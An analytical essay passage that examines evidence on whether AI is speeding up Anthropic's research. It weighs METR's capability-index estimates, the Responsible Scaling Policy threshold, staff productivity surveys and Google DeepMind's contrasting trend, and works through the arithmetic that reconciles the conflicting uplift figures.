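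Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not have been surprised by a multiplier closer to 1.3 or 3. The main public evidence is the AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. AECI scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the baseline period, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8.

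The next table converts METR's estimates using Greenblatt's values (f = 2/3 and a = 0.55). The conversion assumes that AI caused the whole acceleration by speeding up labor and that ideas have not become harder to find.

| METR's estimate | Overall pace | Pace of algorithmic progress | Labor multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest result across analysis choices | 1.1 | 1.15 | 1.3 |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 | 1.6 | 2.4 |
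| Main analysis | 1.9 | 2.35 | 4.7 |
| Highest result across analysis choices | 2.9 | 3.85 | 11.6 |

The highest pace is less than three times the lowest, but the corresponding labor multipliers differ by a factor of nine. The index is therefore a poor measure of how much faster Anthropic's researchers are working, even if AI caused all of the change.

METR offers two readings of the 1.4. The data may understate how good Anthropic's earlier models were, in which case its later progress would look faster than it was and 1.9 would be too high. Alternatively, other developers may tune their models more closely to benchmarks than Anthropic does, in which case 1.4 would be too low as a measure of Anthropic's progress.

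The confidence interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, not the choice of models. That choice can matter a lot with so few data points. Epoch AI prepares the data in four ways when it tests for acceleration, including one that keeps only models that beat every earlier release and another that uses the main numbered releases from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

Individual scores are also uncertain. On Epoch AI's public index, the June 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and the October 2024 version scores 134.3. Epoch AI gives the later version an interval from 129.9 to 138.7, which is about twice as wide as the gain between the two versions.

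Including unreleased models raised the estimate. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, or AI improving its successors), Mowshowitz (2026) compares METR's 1.9 with about 1.7 in an earlier Anthropic system card. He writes that the public models alone could fit a single jump when Mythos arrived, with the same rate of progress before and after, but that the unreleased models rule this out.

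A jump combined with a smaller change in slope remains possible. In *dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026), a LessWrong commenter replotted METR's graph and found that the data also fit a jump with Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times the old one. The trend after October 2025 was about 29 points a year, so the old one was about 15. Over one year, a 4-point jump followed by a slope of 24.5 points a year gives almost the same total as a steady slope of 28.5. In the second year, the forecasts differ by 4 points.

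### Why "twice as fast" depends on the scale

A car that goes from 50 to 100 km/h is twice as fast whether the driver measures in kilometers or miles. A capability index has no such natural unit of distance. Doubling all scores or adding 100 to each would leave the ratio of two slopes unchanged, but stretching one part of the scale more than another would change it:

Ratio on the new scale = ratio on the old scale × (stretch at later scores / stretch at earlier scores)

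Suppose the score of a company's best model rises from 100 to 110 in one year, to 120 in the next and to 140 in the third. Progress in the third year is twice as fast as in each of the first two. If a statistician decides that the top 20 points cover a narrower range of ability and should count as 12, progress is only 1.2 times as fast, even though the models and their answers are the same.

This decision matters in practice because the index has to infer ability from test scores. In the usual version of item response theory, the chance that a model solves a task is:

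P = 1 / (1 + e^(−k × (C − D)))

Here C is the model's capability, D is the difficulty of the task, and k determines how sharply the chance of success rises with capability. The statistician has to estimate all three from the successes and failures alone. METR got its range of 1.1 to 2.9 by changing its assumption about how task difficulty is distributed. According to Brinsa, METR said most of these alternatives fit the data about equally well, so the data can't show which is right.

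Benchmarks near their maximum score are particularly sensitive. Suppose one model solves 90 percent of the tasks on a benchmark and its successor solves 96 percent. If k is 1 and the tasks are equally difficult, the formula puts the gain in capability at 0.98 units. Now suppose 3 percent of the tasks contain errors that make them impossible to solve, so the highest possible score is 97 percent. One of Epoch AI's analyses corrects for guessing and for such ceilings before estimating capability:

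Corrected score = (raw score − guessing rate) / (highest possible score − guessing rate)

With no guessing, the two scores become 92.8 and 99.0 percent and the gain rises to 2.01 units, so a small assumption about faulty tasks doubles the measured progress. METR warns that Anthropic's benchmarks are increasingly saturated, which makes this kind of problem more likely.

The index slope equals the overall progress multiplier only if each additional point requires the same proportional increase in effective compute. A slope of 1.9 understates the speedup in effective compute growth if points near the top of the scale require larger increases, and overstates it if they require smaller ones.

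The link to ordinary work is even less certain. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) describes the result as roughly two years of benchmark gains at the earlier pace in one year. The index covers tasks with checkable answers, so the result doesn't mean that Anthropic's models became useful twice as fast. METR warned that less clearly defined work may not have followed the same trend.

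### How much of the acceleration came from AI

METR tentatively estimates, as a subjective judgment, that AI accounted for about 80 percent of the acceleration. If the pace is 1.9 times the old one, 80 percent of the extra 0.9 is 0.72, so AI alone would have raised the pace to 1.72 times the old one. By the same calculation, the total would have to reach 2.25 times the old pace for AI alone to double it.

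Anthropic's staff did not agree on how much AI had contributed. One researcher told METR that people used to skip experiments that took a day or two to set up, but now tried far more ideas with AI's help. Another thought hiring was probably the largest factor. The informal estimate of a twelvefold uplift came from Slack polls that staff answered with emoji reactions, and METR treated it as very loose evidence.

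Lorica writes that METR's researchers ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause of the acceleration. Under the formula for overall progress, the acceleration must therefore have come from faster algorithmic progress, whether AI or something else caused it.

In a November 2026 comment in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (LessWrong, begun in 2024), the writer nostalgebraist suggested a cause other than AI for the faster rise in Anthropic's scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index in late 2025. OpenAI's scores had begun to rise about twice as fast in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, which it trained to work through problems step by step using large-scale reinforcement learning. Anthropic's scores showed no such change until late 2025, when they showed a similar one. Nobody credited coding agents with OpenAI's speedup, because agents were still poor in 2024, so Anthropic's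 later speedup may have had the same cause as OpenAI's.

METR's finding about training compute doesn't refute this, because a new training method can get more out of the same computing power. METR itself judged that factors other than AI played a large part in late 2025. The main disagreement is about why progress was still fast in October 2026. METR had evidence on this, but Anthropic redacted it, so outsiders can't tell how well it counters nostalgebraist's argument.

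Under their agreement, Anthropic could remove any information that wasn't public, while METR could disclose the removals and say whether its findings depended on the missing material. A table in METR's report lists what Anthropic withheld, including key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. The estimates of algorithmic progress would have let readers check how much of the overall change came from f × m.

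Anthropic said the redactions were meant to avoid helping other developers move faster. Its co-founder Sam McCandlish acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. Before METR had reached a conclusion, Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divides computing power between capabilities and safety. METR disclosed that one of its team members had received and declined a job offer from Anthropic, and that a colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work. METR also said that criticizing redactions could affect its future access to companies.

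If AI did cause most of the acceleration, this is evidence about how much compute limits progress. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, argues that a twofold speedup from labor, without faster growth in compute, rules out the strongest versions of the bottleneck view. The formulas support this argument. With an elasticity of substitution of 0.5 and equal weights on labor and experiment compute, more labor can at most double the pace of algorithmic improvement. If algorithms make up two thirds of progress, the overall pace can then rise by a factor of at most 1.67. This is less than METR's estimate, even after removing the fifth that METR didn't attribute to AI.

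The argument weakens if the true pace is 1.4, which is under that limit. It also doesn't rule out bottlenecks that appear later. With an elasticity of 0.71, the overall pace would be limited to about 4. Davidson adds that many new algorithms might emerge only as training runs grow, in which case faster researchers couldn't speed up algorithmic progress much unless training compute also grew faster. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration in the next year, but Anthropic redacted that analysis too.

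### Anthropic's threshold

A pace of about 2 is not enough by itself to cross the threshold in Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy. According to Cotra's summary of the July 2026 version, Anthropic must observe or expect the doubling, and the acceleration must be plausibly attributable to AI automating research rather than to faster growth in compute or other inputs. The table breaks the wording of her summary into parts.

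| Part of the threshold | What it decides |
|---|---|
| "observe or expect" | A forecast is enough, even if the pace has not yet doubled |
| "overall" capabilities progress | Doubling only algorithmic progress is not enough |
| "twice as fast" | The required ratio is 2, but on a scale that analysts have to choose |
| "fastest sustained rate" | The baseline is the best lasting pace, not the average |
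| before AI contributed much | The baseline should contain little help from AI |
| "plausibly attributable" | AI's role needs to be plausible, not proven |

METR's baseline of March 2024 to October 2025 matches these terms only roughly. If AI assistance already made progress 1.1 times as fast during that period, the 1.9 multiplier becomes 2.09 relative to a period without AI assistance. But if progress in an earlier period was 15 percent faster than in METR's baseline, the multiplier relative to that earlier period is only 1.65. METR also warned that Anthropic's progress before late 2025 may have been unusually slow, in which case the multiplier relative to a more typical pace would also be lower.

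The attribution condition can be read strictly or loosely. The strict reading requires AI alone to double the pace, and METR's central estimates are too low for that. The loose reading requires the total pace to double, with AI as the likely main cause, which fits METR's estimates if the pace really has doubled. Cotra's conclusion that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold follows more easily from the loose reading.

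Anthropic's public statements moved towards a multiplier of 2 during 2026. In May, METR wrote that the company's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because the argument overlooked how much AI could accelerate research before automating it completely. The later threshold covers that kind of acceleration.

In its public risk report in August, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research significantly, but "not yet by a factor of 2". In a private version, its central estimate was just under 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but that the true figure could plausibly be above 2. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a pace 1.97 times the old one. Brinsa reports that METR thought "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

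METR was right about that. A gap of 1.5 percent is meaningless when reasonable methods give results anywhere from 1.1 to 2.9, and the public wording made the distance from the threshold seem clearer than the private report did. The public statement was still not false as a description of Anthropic's best estimate. METR's own conclusion was also uncertain, since it said only that the July models had plausibly crossed the early warning threshold.

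In early November, Anthropic said in a securities filing that it might "imminently meet" the threshold. In an amended filing on November 10, it said it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models. Because of the word "expect", Anthropic could accept that the threshold applied without agreeing with Cotra that AI had already doubled the pace.

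Greenblatt had made a related point about the April system card. There, Anthropic discounted the recent acceleration because any help from AI would have come from earlier models. Greenblatt replied that if weaker models had sped up research a lot, the stronger one should speed it up even more. If a threshold counts expected progress, evidence that earlier models sped up research is a reason for more concern about the new one.

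### Google DeepMind's steady trend

By contrast, Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, reported in October 2026 that it had found no significant speedup in its AI progress, according to *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (Decrypt, 2026). Its internal capability index had risen at a steady rate. AI wrote most of its production code, but about 88 percent of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute to the work. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, which the laboratory attributed to more compute and organizational investment.

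AI could have helped a lot even if the trend stayed steady. If ideas were getting harder to find, growing help from AI may have kept the pace from falling. An acceleration could also be too small to see. If AI made researchers twice as fast, Greenblatt's values would put algorithmic progress at 1.46 times the old pace and overall progress at 1.31 times. That is close to the lower figure that would not have surprised METR at Anthropic, and a few noisy model scores could hide it. Before METR's assessment, Greenblatt expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026, according to Mowshowitz.

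The two companies' indices may also use different benchmarks and baselines, so their slopes aren't directly comparable. But if both trends are roughly right, they may differ because AI helped more at Anthropic than at Google DeepMind, or because Anthropic was catching up on a method that its competitors already used.

By late November, Google DeepMind was describing its own progress differently. *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (The News International, 2026) reports that Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the laboratory's leaders, called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in the laboratory's recent gains. AI could be a major factor without doubling the pace of progress, and a laboratory can release models more often by dividing the same progress into smaller steps.

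## How far definitions explain conflicting figures from one company

METR's survey of 349 technical workers, run from February to April 2026, provides the clearest evidence of how much a definition can change an answer. METR asked the same people about speed and about value, so differences in people, dates or AI tools can't explain the gap. The median answer was 3 for speed and between 1.4 and 2 for value, depending on the wording. Changing the definition therefore changed the median by a factor of 1.5 to 2.1.

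The survey had one main question about speed and three about value, which METR defined as what "you, your team or your leadership would find valuable". The table paraphrases the questions.

| Question | Answer if AI doubles the value of someone's work |
|---|---|
| Speed: how much longer would your tasks have taken without AI? | Depends on the tasks |
| Months: how long would you have needed without AI to deliver work as valuable as last month's? | 2 months |
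| Copies: how many people just like you, but without AI, would your team have to hire to replace you? | 2 or more |
| Fraction: what share of the value would you have delivered without AI? | One half |

METR expected the speed answers to be the highest, but the value answers were less predictable. The answers about months and fractions didn't match. METR also expected people to name more copies than months, since several people can't share one person's job without some loss. If output grows with team size to the power 0.7, for example, doubling output takes 2.7 copies. The answers showed no clear difference between copies and months. Respondents may have had a rough sense of how much AI helps them and given similar numbers whatever the question.

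The sample is not representative of technical workers. METR found people through GitHub, university and conference directories, its own staff and their contacts, and the social network X. Only about 2 percent of the people it emailed took part, and it paid about 70 percent of participants an average of $200 each. Academics and PhD students made up 37 percent of the sample, and half of respondents regularly used Claude Code. People who had thought a lot about AI, or used it in unusual ways, were probably more likely to finish a long survey.

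METR removed 10 of the original 359 responses because they contained too many contradictions or impossible answers. Only about a third of respondents had no such problems. The most common problem was reporting shares of working time that added up to far more than 100 percent. Most results stayed the same under stricter or looser filters, but the median for speed could shift.

METR's own employees reported the smallest value gains of any group. They knew that developers in METR's 2025 trial had overestimated how much AI helped them, and METR leans weakly towards thinking this made its staff's answers more accurate. But the staff may have overcorrected, or AI may help less with their work. METR considers averages as high as the survey's plausible, but suspects that respondents would have given lower numbers if they had thought longer about the questions.

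### Anthropic's figures

Anthropic's published estimates differ from each other much more than the two medians in METR's survey, but they also come from different people and cover different models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4.5 reports the first of the company's recent staff surveys. Eighteen technical staff, most recruited from the company's 30 heaviest users of Claude Code, spent more than two hours testing the model on their own research tasks. Their median productivity gain was 100 percent and the mean 220 percent. Half reported gains below 100 percent, so the other half must have averaged more than 340 percent.

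Three months later, the mean fell to 152 percent for a better model, while the median stayed at 100 percent. For its *System Card* (2026) on Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic deliberately included people from general research channels and from infrastructure and maintenance roles. The answers ranged from 30 to 700 percent. The change in respondents can explain the lower mean, so the drop isn't evidence that the newer model helped less. None of the 16 respondents thought the step from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 was bigger than the step before it, which fits the unchanged median.

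The figure of 4 for Claude Mythos Preview comes from a much larger group. According to METR, it was a Slack poll of 130 people. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model gives the figure as a geometric mean "on the order of 4×" relative to having no AI assistance, while Kwa calls it a median. The two averages are equal if the answers spread out by similar ratios above and below the middle, so the different labels may not matter much.

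Dario Amodei gave a much lower estimate in a February 2026 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, saying that coding models were providing a "total factor" speedup of 15 to 20 percent. Economists use "total factor productivity" for output relative to all inputs combined, so his estimate seems to describe the speed of the company's work as a whole, with staff and computing power unchanged.

The table states all the figures as ratios.

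| Date | Model | Figure | Quantity | Baseline | Method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | Opus 4.5 | Median 2, mean 3.2 | Personal productivity | Not stated | Survey of 18 staff, mostly heavy users |
| February 2026 | Opus 4.6 | Median 2, mean 2.52 | Personal productivity | Not stated | Survey of 16 staff in a wider range of roles |
| February 2026 | Coding models in general | 1.15 to 1.20 | "Total factor" speedup | Not stated | Amodei's judgment |
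| April 2026 | Mythos Preview | About 4 | Personal productivity | No AI | Slack poll of 130 people |
| April 2026 | Mythos Preview | Below 2 | Overall progress multiplier | No help from AI | Calculation from the poll |
| Autumn 2026 | Internal models | About 12 | Informal estimate of uplift | Not stated | Emoji reactions on Slack |

The last productivity figure is six times the first median. As a percentage gain, it is 1,100 percent, which is 55 to 73 times Amodei's estimate of 15 to 20 percent. Much of that difference comes from comparing individual productivity with a company's progress.

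Anthropic once planned to use the survey figures in its safety decisions. To rule out that Opus 4.5 could do the work of an entry-level researcher, the survey had to show a median productivity boost below 3 and fewer than half of respondents believing the model could fully automate a junior researcher's job. If the median for Mythos Preview was also near 4, it would have failed the productivity condition. But Anthropic had described the limit as provisional, and it set no such limit in the Opus 4.6 survey.

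### What "four times as productive" could mean

Greenblatt's main objection to the Mythos figure is that Anthropic didn't explain what it measured. The company didn't give the question's wording or say how long people spent answering. It wrote that it took the result seriously and that the result matched its own experience, but this left unclear whether Anthropic believed the gain was fourfold. In Redwood Research's post, Greenblatt points out that the fourfold figure could be a serial labor multiplier, a parallel labor multiplier or an uplift on new tasks.

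His own low-confidence guess for the serial labor multiplier was about 1.55, or about 1.75 for research engineering alone. He also thought that Anthropic employees who had considered the question in some detail would put it closer to 1.5 than to 4. He offered no measurements for either number, so his estimate isn't stronger evidence than the poll, but readers do know which quantity he was estimating.

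Greenblatt asked Anthropic to publish details of the survey and to say what particular leaders believed the serial multiplier was. He also hoped an outside organization would interview staff, preferably in the same way at every AI company. If Anthropic thought the survey mostly captured impressions, he wanted it to say so.

Zvi Mowshowitz's *Opus 4.7 Part 1* reports that an extended survey in Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.7 was about Mythos, not the new model. Most respondents didn't expect Mythos to become a full replacement for an entry-level researcher. They were almost evenly divided on whether it would manage ambiguous week-long tasks, and more optimistic about well-specified ones. These answers make a literal fourfold speedup of all work harder to believe, but they don't rule it out, because an assistant can save a lot of time without being able to work alone for a week.

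Anthropic itself doubted whether staff had thought through the definition, which supports Greenblatt's complaint. But when it later said the true uplift was probably somewhat lower than reported, it didn't make clear whether it had 3 or 1.5 in mind.

### METR's criticism of the survey evidence

METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* criticized Anthropic's February survey in May 2026. The criticism was mainly about the question of whether Opus 4.6 could soon replace an entry-level researcher, not the productivity percentages. The most skeptical answer available was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50 percent, so someone who thought the chance was 1 percent had to give the same answer as someone who thought it was 45 percent.

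METR also thought the survey's presentation could lead staff to understate what the model could do. In the introduction, Anthropic told them that their answers would help decide whether to rule out a higher safety level, and a heading referred to abilities "that we don't expect to see" within three months. Anthropic then sent follow-up direct messages only to the five people whose answers implied more risk. In the original version of its review, METR added that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as negative.

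Several of the five had given other answers that didn't fit with their first, such as very low estimates of their own uplift. In follow-up conversations, Anthropic found that they had either been thinking of a different or easier threshold, or became more pessimistic after reflection. Anthropic held no such conversations for its survey of 18 staff about Mythos. One respondent thought that model could already replace an entry-level researcher or engineer, and four gave it an even chance of doing so with three more months of work on the software around it. Anthropic suspected that these numbers would also have fallen after a conversation.

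METR's objections don't show that the productivity percentages were too high. The framing could have made people understate the model's abilities, while METR's earlier trial suggests that people overestimate how much AI speeds them up. These two errors could partly cancel out, and nobody has measured either for this survey. METR still agreed that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low, basing this mainly on its own tests and the model's months of public use.

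### Converting the figures to one quantity

METR guesses that people answering Anthropic's surveys think about the tasks they do now, which would make their answers uplifts on new tasks. Under a Cobb-Douglas function, an analyst can convert such an answer into a value uplift. Let N be the uplift on new tasks, w the share of time spent on work that AI speeds up, and g the speedup factor for that work. The time share stays the same under Cobb-Douglas, so:

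N = (1 − w) + w × g

Value uplift = g^w

Solving the first equation for g and putting the result into the second gives:

Value uplift = (1 + (N − 1)/w)^w

METR's survey provides a rough check on the formula. For a speed answer of 3, the formula gives a value uplift of 2.24 if w is one half and 1.73 if it is one quarter. Respondents' value answers were between 1.4 and 2, so the formula may not lower the speed figure enough.

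The next table applies it to Anthropic's staff estimates. The overall progress figures treat value uplift as a serial labor multiplier, as Kwa does, and use Greenblatt's labor exponent of 0.55 and his assumption that algorithms account for two thirds of progress. They leave out the slowdown from ideas getting harder to find.

| Staff answer | Value uplift (w = 1/4 to 1/2) | Overall progress after this conversion | Overall progress if the answer is already a serial multiplier |
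|---|---|---|---|
| 2 (Opus 4.5 and 4.6, medians) | 1.50 to 1.73 | 1.17 to 1.24 | 1.31 |
| 4 (Mythos Preview) | 1.90 to 2.65 | 1.28 to 1.47 | 1.76 |
| 12 (internal models, autumn 2026) | 2.59 to 4.80 | 1.46 to 1.91 | 2.95 |

For Mythos, the poll's figure of 4 is 2.6 times Greenblatt's estimate of 1.55. The conversion lowers the poll's figure to between 1.9 and 2.65, which is 1.2 to 1.7 times his estimate. If staff did base their answers on their new tasks, the difference in definition explains 43 to 79 percent of the gap on a log scale.

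There is some evidence that Anthropic's staff were describing value rather than speed. In METR's survey, technical workers gave medians of 3 for speed and 2 for value in March 2026, with the value figure taken from the question that covered several years. Anthropic's staff gave a median of 2 for Opus 4.6 at about the same time. If they were describing speed, they were getting less from AI than METR's respondents, half of whom regularly used Claude Code. If they were describing value, the two medians match. The match could be a coincidence, since one survey had only 16 people and the other had a self-selected sample, but it is a reason not to discount the Opus 4.6 figure automatically.

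Amodei's estimate is easier to compare with Greenblatt's. Under Greenblatt's assumptions, Amodei's 15 to 20 percent implies a serial labor multiplier between 1.45 and 1.61 if it describes overall progress, or between 1.29 and 1.39 if it describes algorithmic progress alone. Greenblatt's own estimate of 1.55 falls inside the first range and implies an overall speedup of 18 percent. The two estimates are two months apart and Greenblatt's is about a stronger model, but they are close enough that definitions can account for nearly all of the apparent conflict.

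### Two ways to make Anthropic's numbers agree

The Opus 4.6 median of 2 also fits Amodei's 15 to 20 percent after the conversion in the table, which gives 17 to 24 percent. But there is a different explanation, in which staff answers need no correction. It relies on Anthropic's April figure of about 40 for the staff uplift that would double overall progress. Algorithms would have to improve 2.5 times as fast for that, which implies this labor exponent:

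ln 2.5 / ln 40 = 0.25

With this exponent, a literal doubling of productivity speeds up overall progress by 13 percent. The Opus 4.6 mean of 2.52 gives a speedup of 17 percent, and the poll's figure of 4 gives 27 percent.

Two accounts are consistent with the spring figures. Staff may have overstated how much AI was worth to the company, and labor may be fairly important to progress. Or their answers may have been right, and labor may matter much less because computing power limits research. Both accounts imply a small overall speedup in early 2026, and the published numbers from that time aren't enough to tell which is correct.

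The two accounts make different predictions as AI improves. If researchers really were 12 times as productive in the autumn, the low exponent implies that overall progress was 1.57 times as fast, while the higher exponent implies up to 1.91 times. The higher figure is close to the pace METR measured, which slightly favors the higher exponent, but METR's range of plausible values includes both figures.

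### Better models and biased answers

Better models account for part of the increase in the staff estimates. A commenter on the LessWrong version of Redwood Research's post divided 4, the figure for Mythos, by the mean of 2.52 for Opus 4.6 and concluded that Mythos was 59 percent better for productivity. But the 4 is a geometric mean and the 2.52 is an arithmetic mean. Given that arithmetic mean and a highest answer of 8, the geometric mean for Opus 4.6 can't have been above about 2.34. The geometric mean for Mythos was therefore at least 1.7 times as high.

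Anthropic's code output suggests that much of this increase was real. Applying Kwa's square-root formula to the growth in code gives a value uplift of 1.6 for the last quarter of 2025 and 2.4 for the first quarter of 2026, when staff began using Mythos. This is a 1.5-fold increase, and it doesn't depend on how productive staff felt. The later increase from 4 to 12 has much weaker support. Models had improved by then, but the figure of 12 comes from emoji reactions, and staff may have been answering a different question.

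Self-reports may also be too high at every date. In METR's 2025 trial, developers remembered a speedup factor about one and a half times the measured one. If Anthropic's staff overestimated by the same factor, the converted Mythos figure would fall from 1.9–2.65 to 1.3–1.8. Greenblatt's 1.55 is in the middle of that lower range. But the trial's 16 developers used much older tools and had less experience with AI than Anthropic's staff do now, so their error is only an example of how large the bias could be.

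### Figures that can't be reconciled

A serial labor multiplier of 4 for Mythos contradicts Greenblatt's guess of 1.55, because both would describe the same model at the same company in the same month. For 4 to be right, his guess would have to be too low by a factor of 2.6. The poll and his guess are compatible only if staff were answering a different question, overestimating their gains, or both.

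Kwa's central estimate of 2.5 also conflicts with Greenblatt's 1.55, because both are serial labor multipliers. Kwa used code output from the second quarter of 2026, when AI was more useful than at the beginning of the year. Under his square-root formula, the growth in code between the first and second quarters raised the multiplier by a factor of 1.17, which explains about a third of the gap on a log scale. The rest is a real disagreement about how much AI was helping. Kwa's estimate could be too high if code became wordier or more of it was low-value, while Greenblatt made his guess before Anthropic published its code data.

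Anthropic and Greenblatt also disagree about whether doubling overall progress would take an uplift of about 40 or about 5. If both mean a serial labor multiplier, these figures imply labor exponents of 0.25 and 0.55 respectively. Better surveys of staff productivity wouldn't resolve this, because the disagreement is about how much a given gain in productivity speeds up progress.

Two of Anthropic's own figures are the hardest to reconcile. In April, Anthropic calculated that AI would need to give staff an uplift of about 40 to double the pace of progress by making them more productive. By August, its private central estimate was that AI had multiplied that pace by just under 2. The April calculation would then imply a staff uplift of nearly 40, more than three times even the informal estimate from the autumn. Either Anthropic had changed its view of how much productivity affects progress,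 or AI was speeding up research in ways that the April calculation left out, such as choosing better experiments or doing research with little human involvement.
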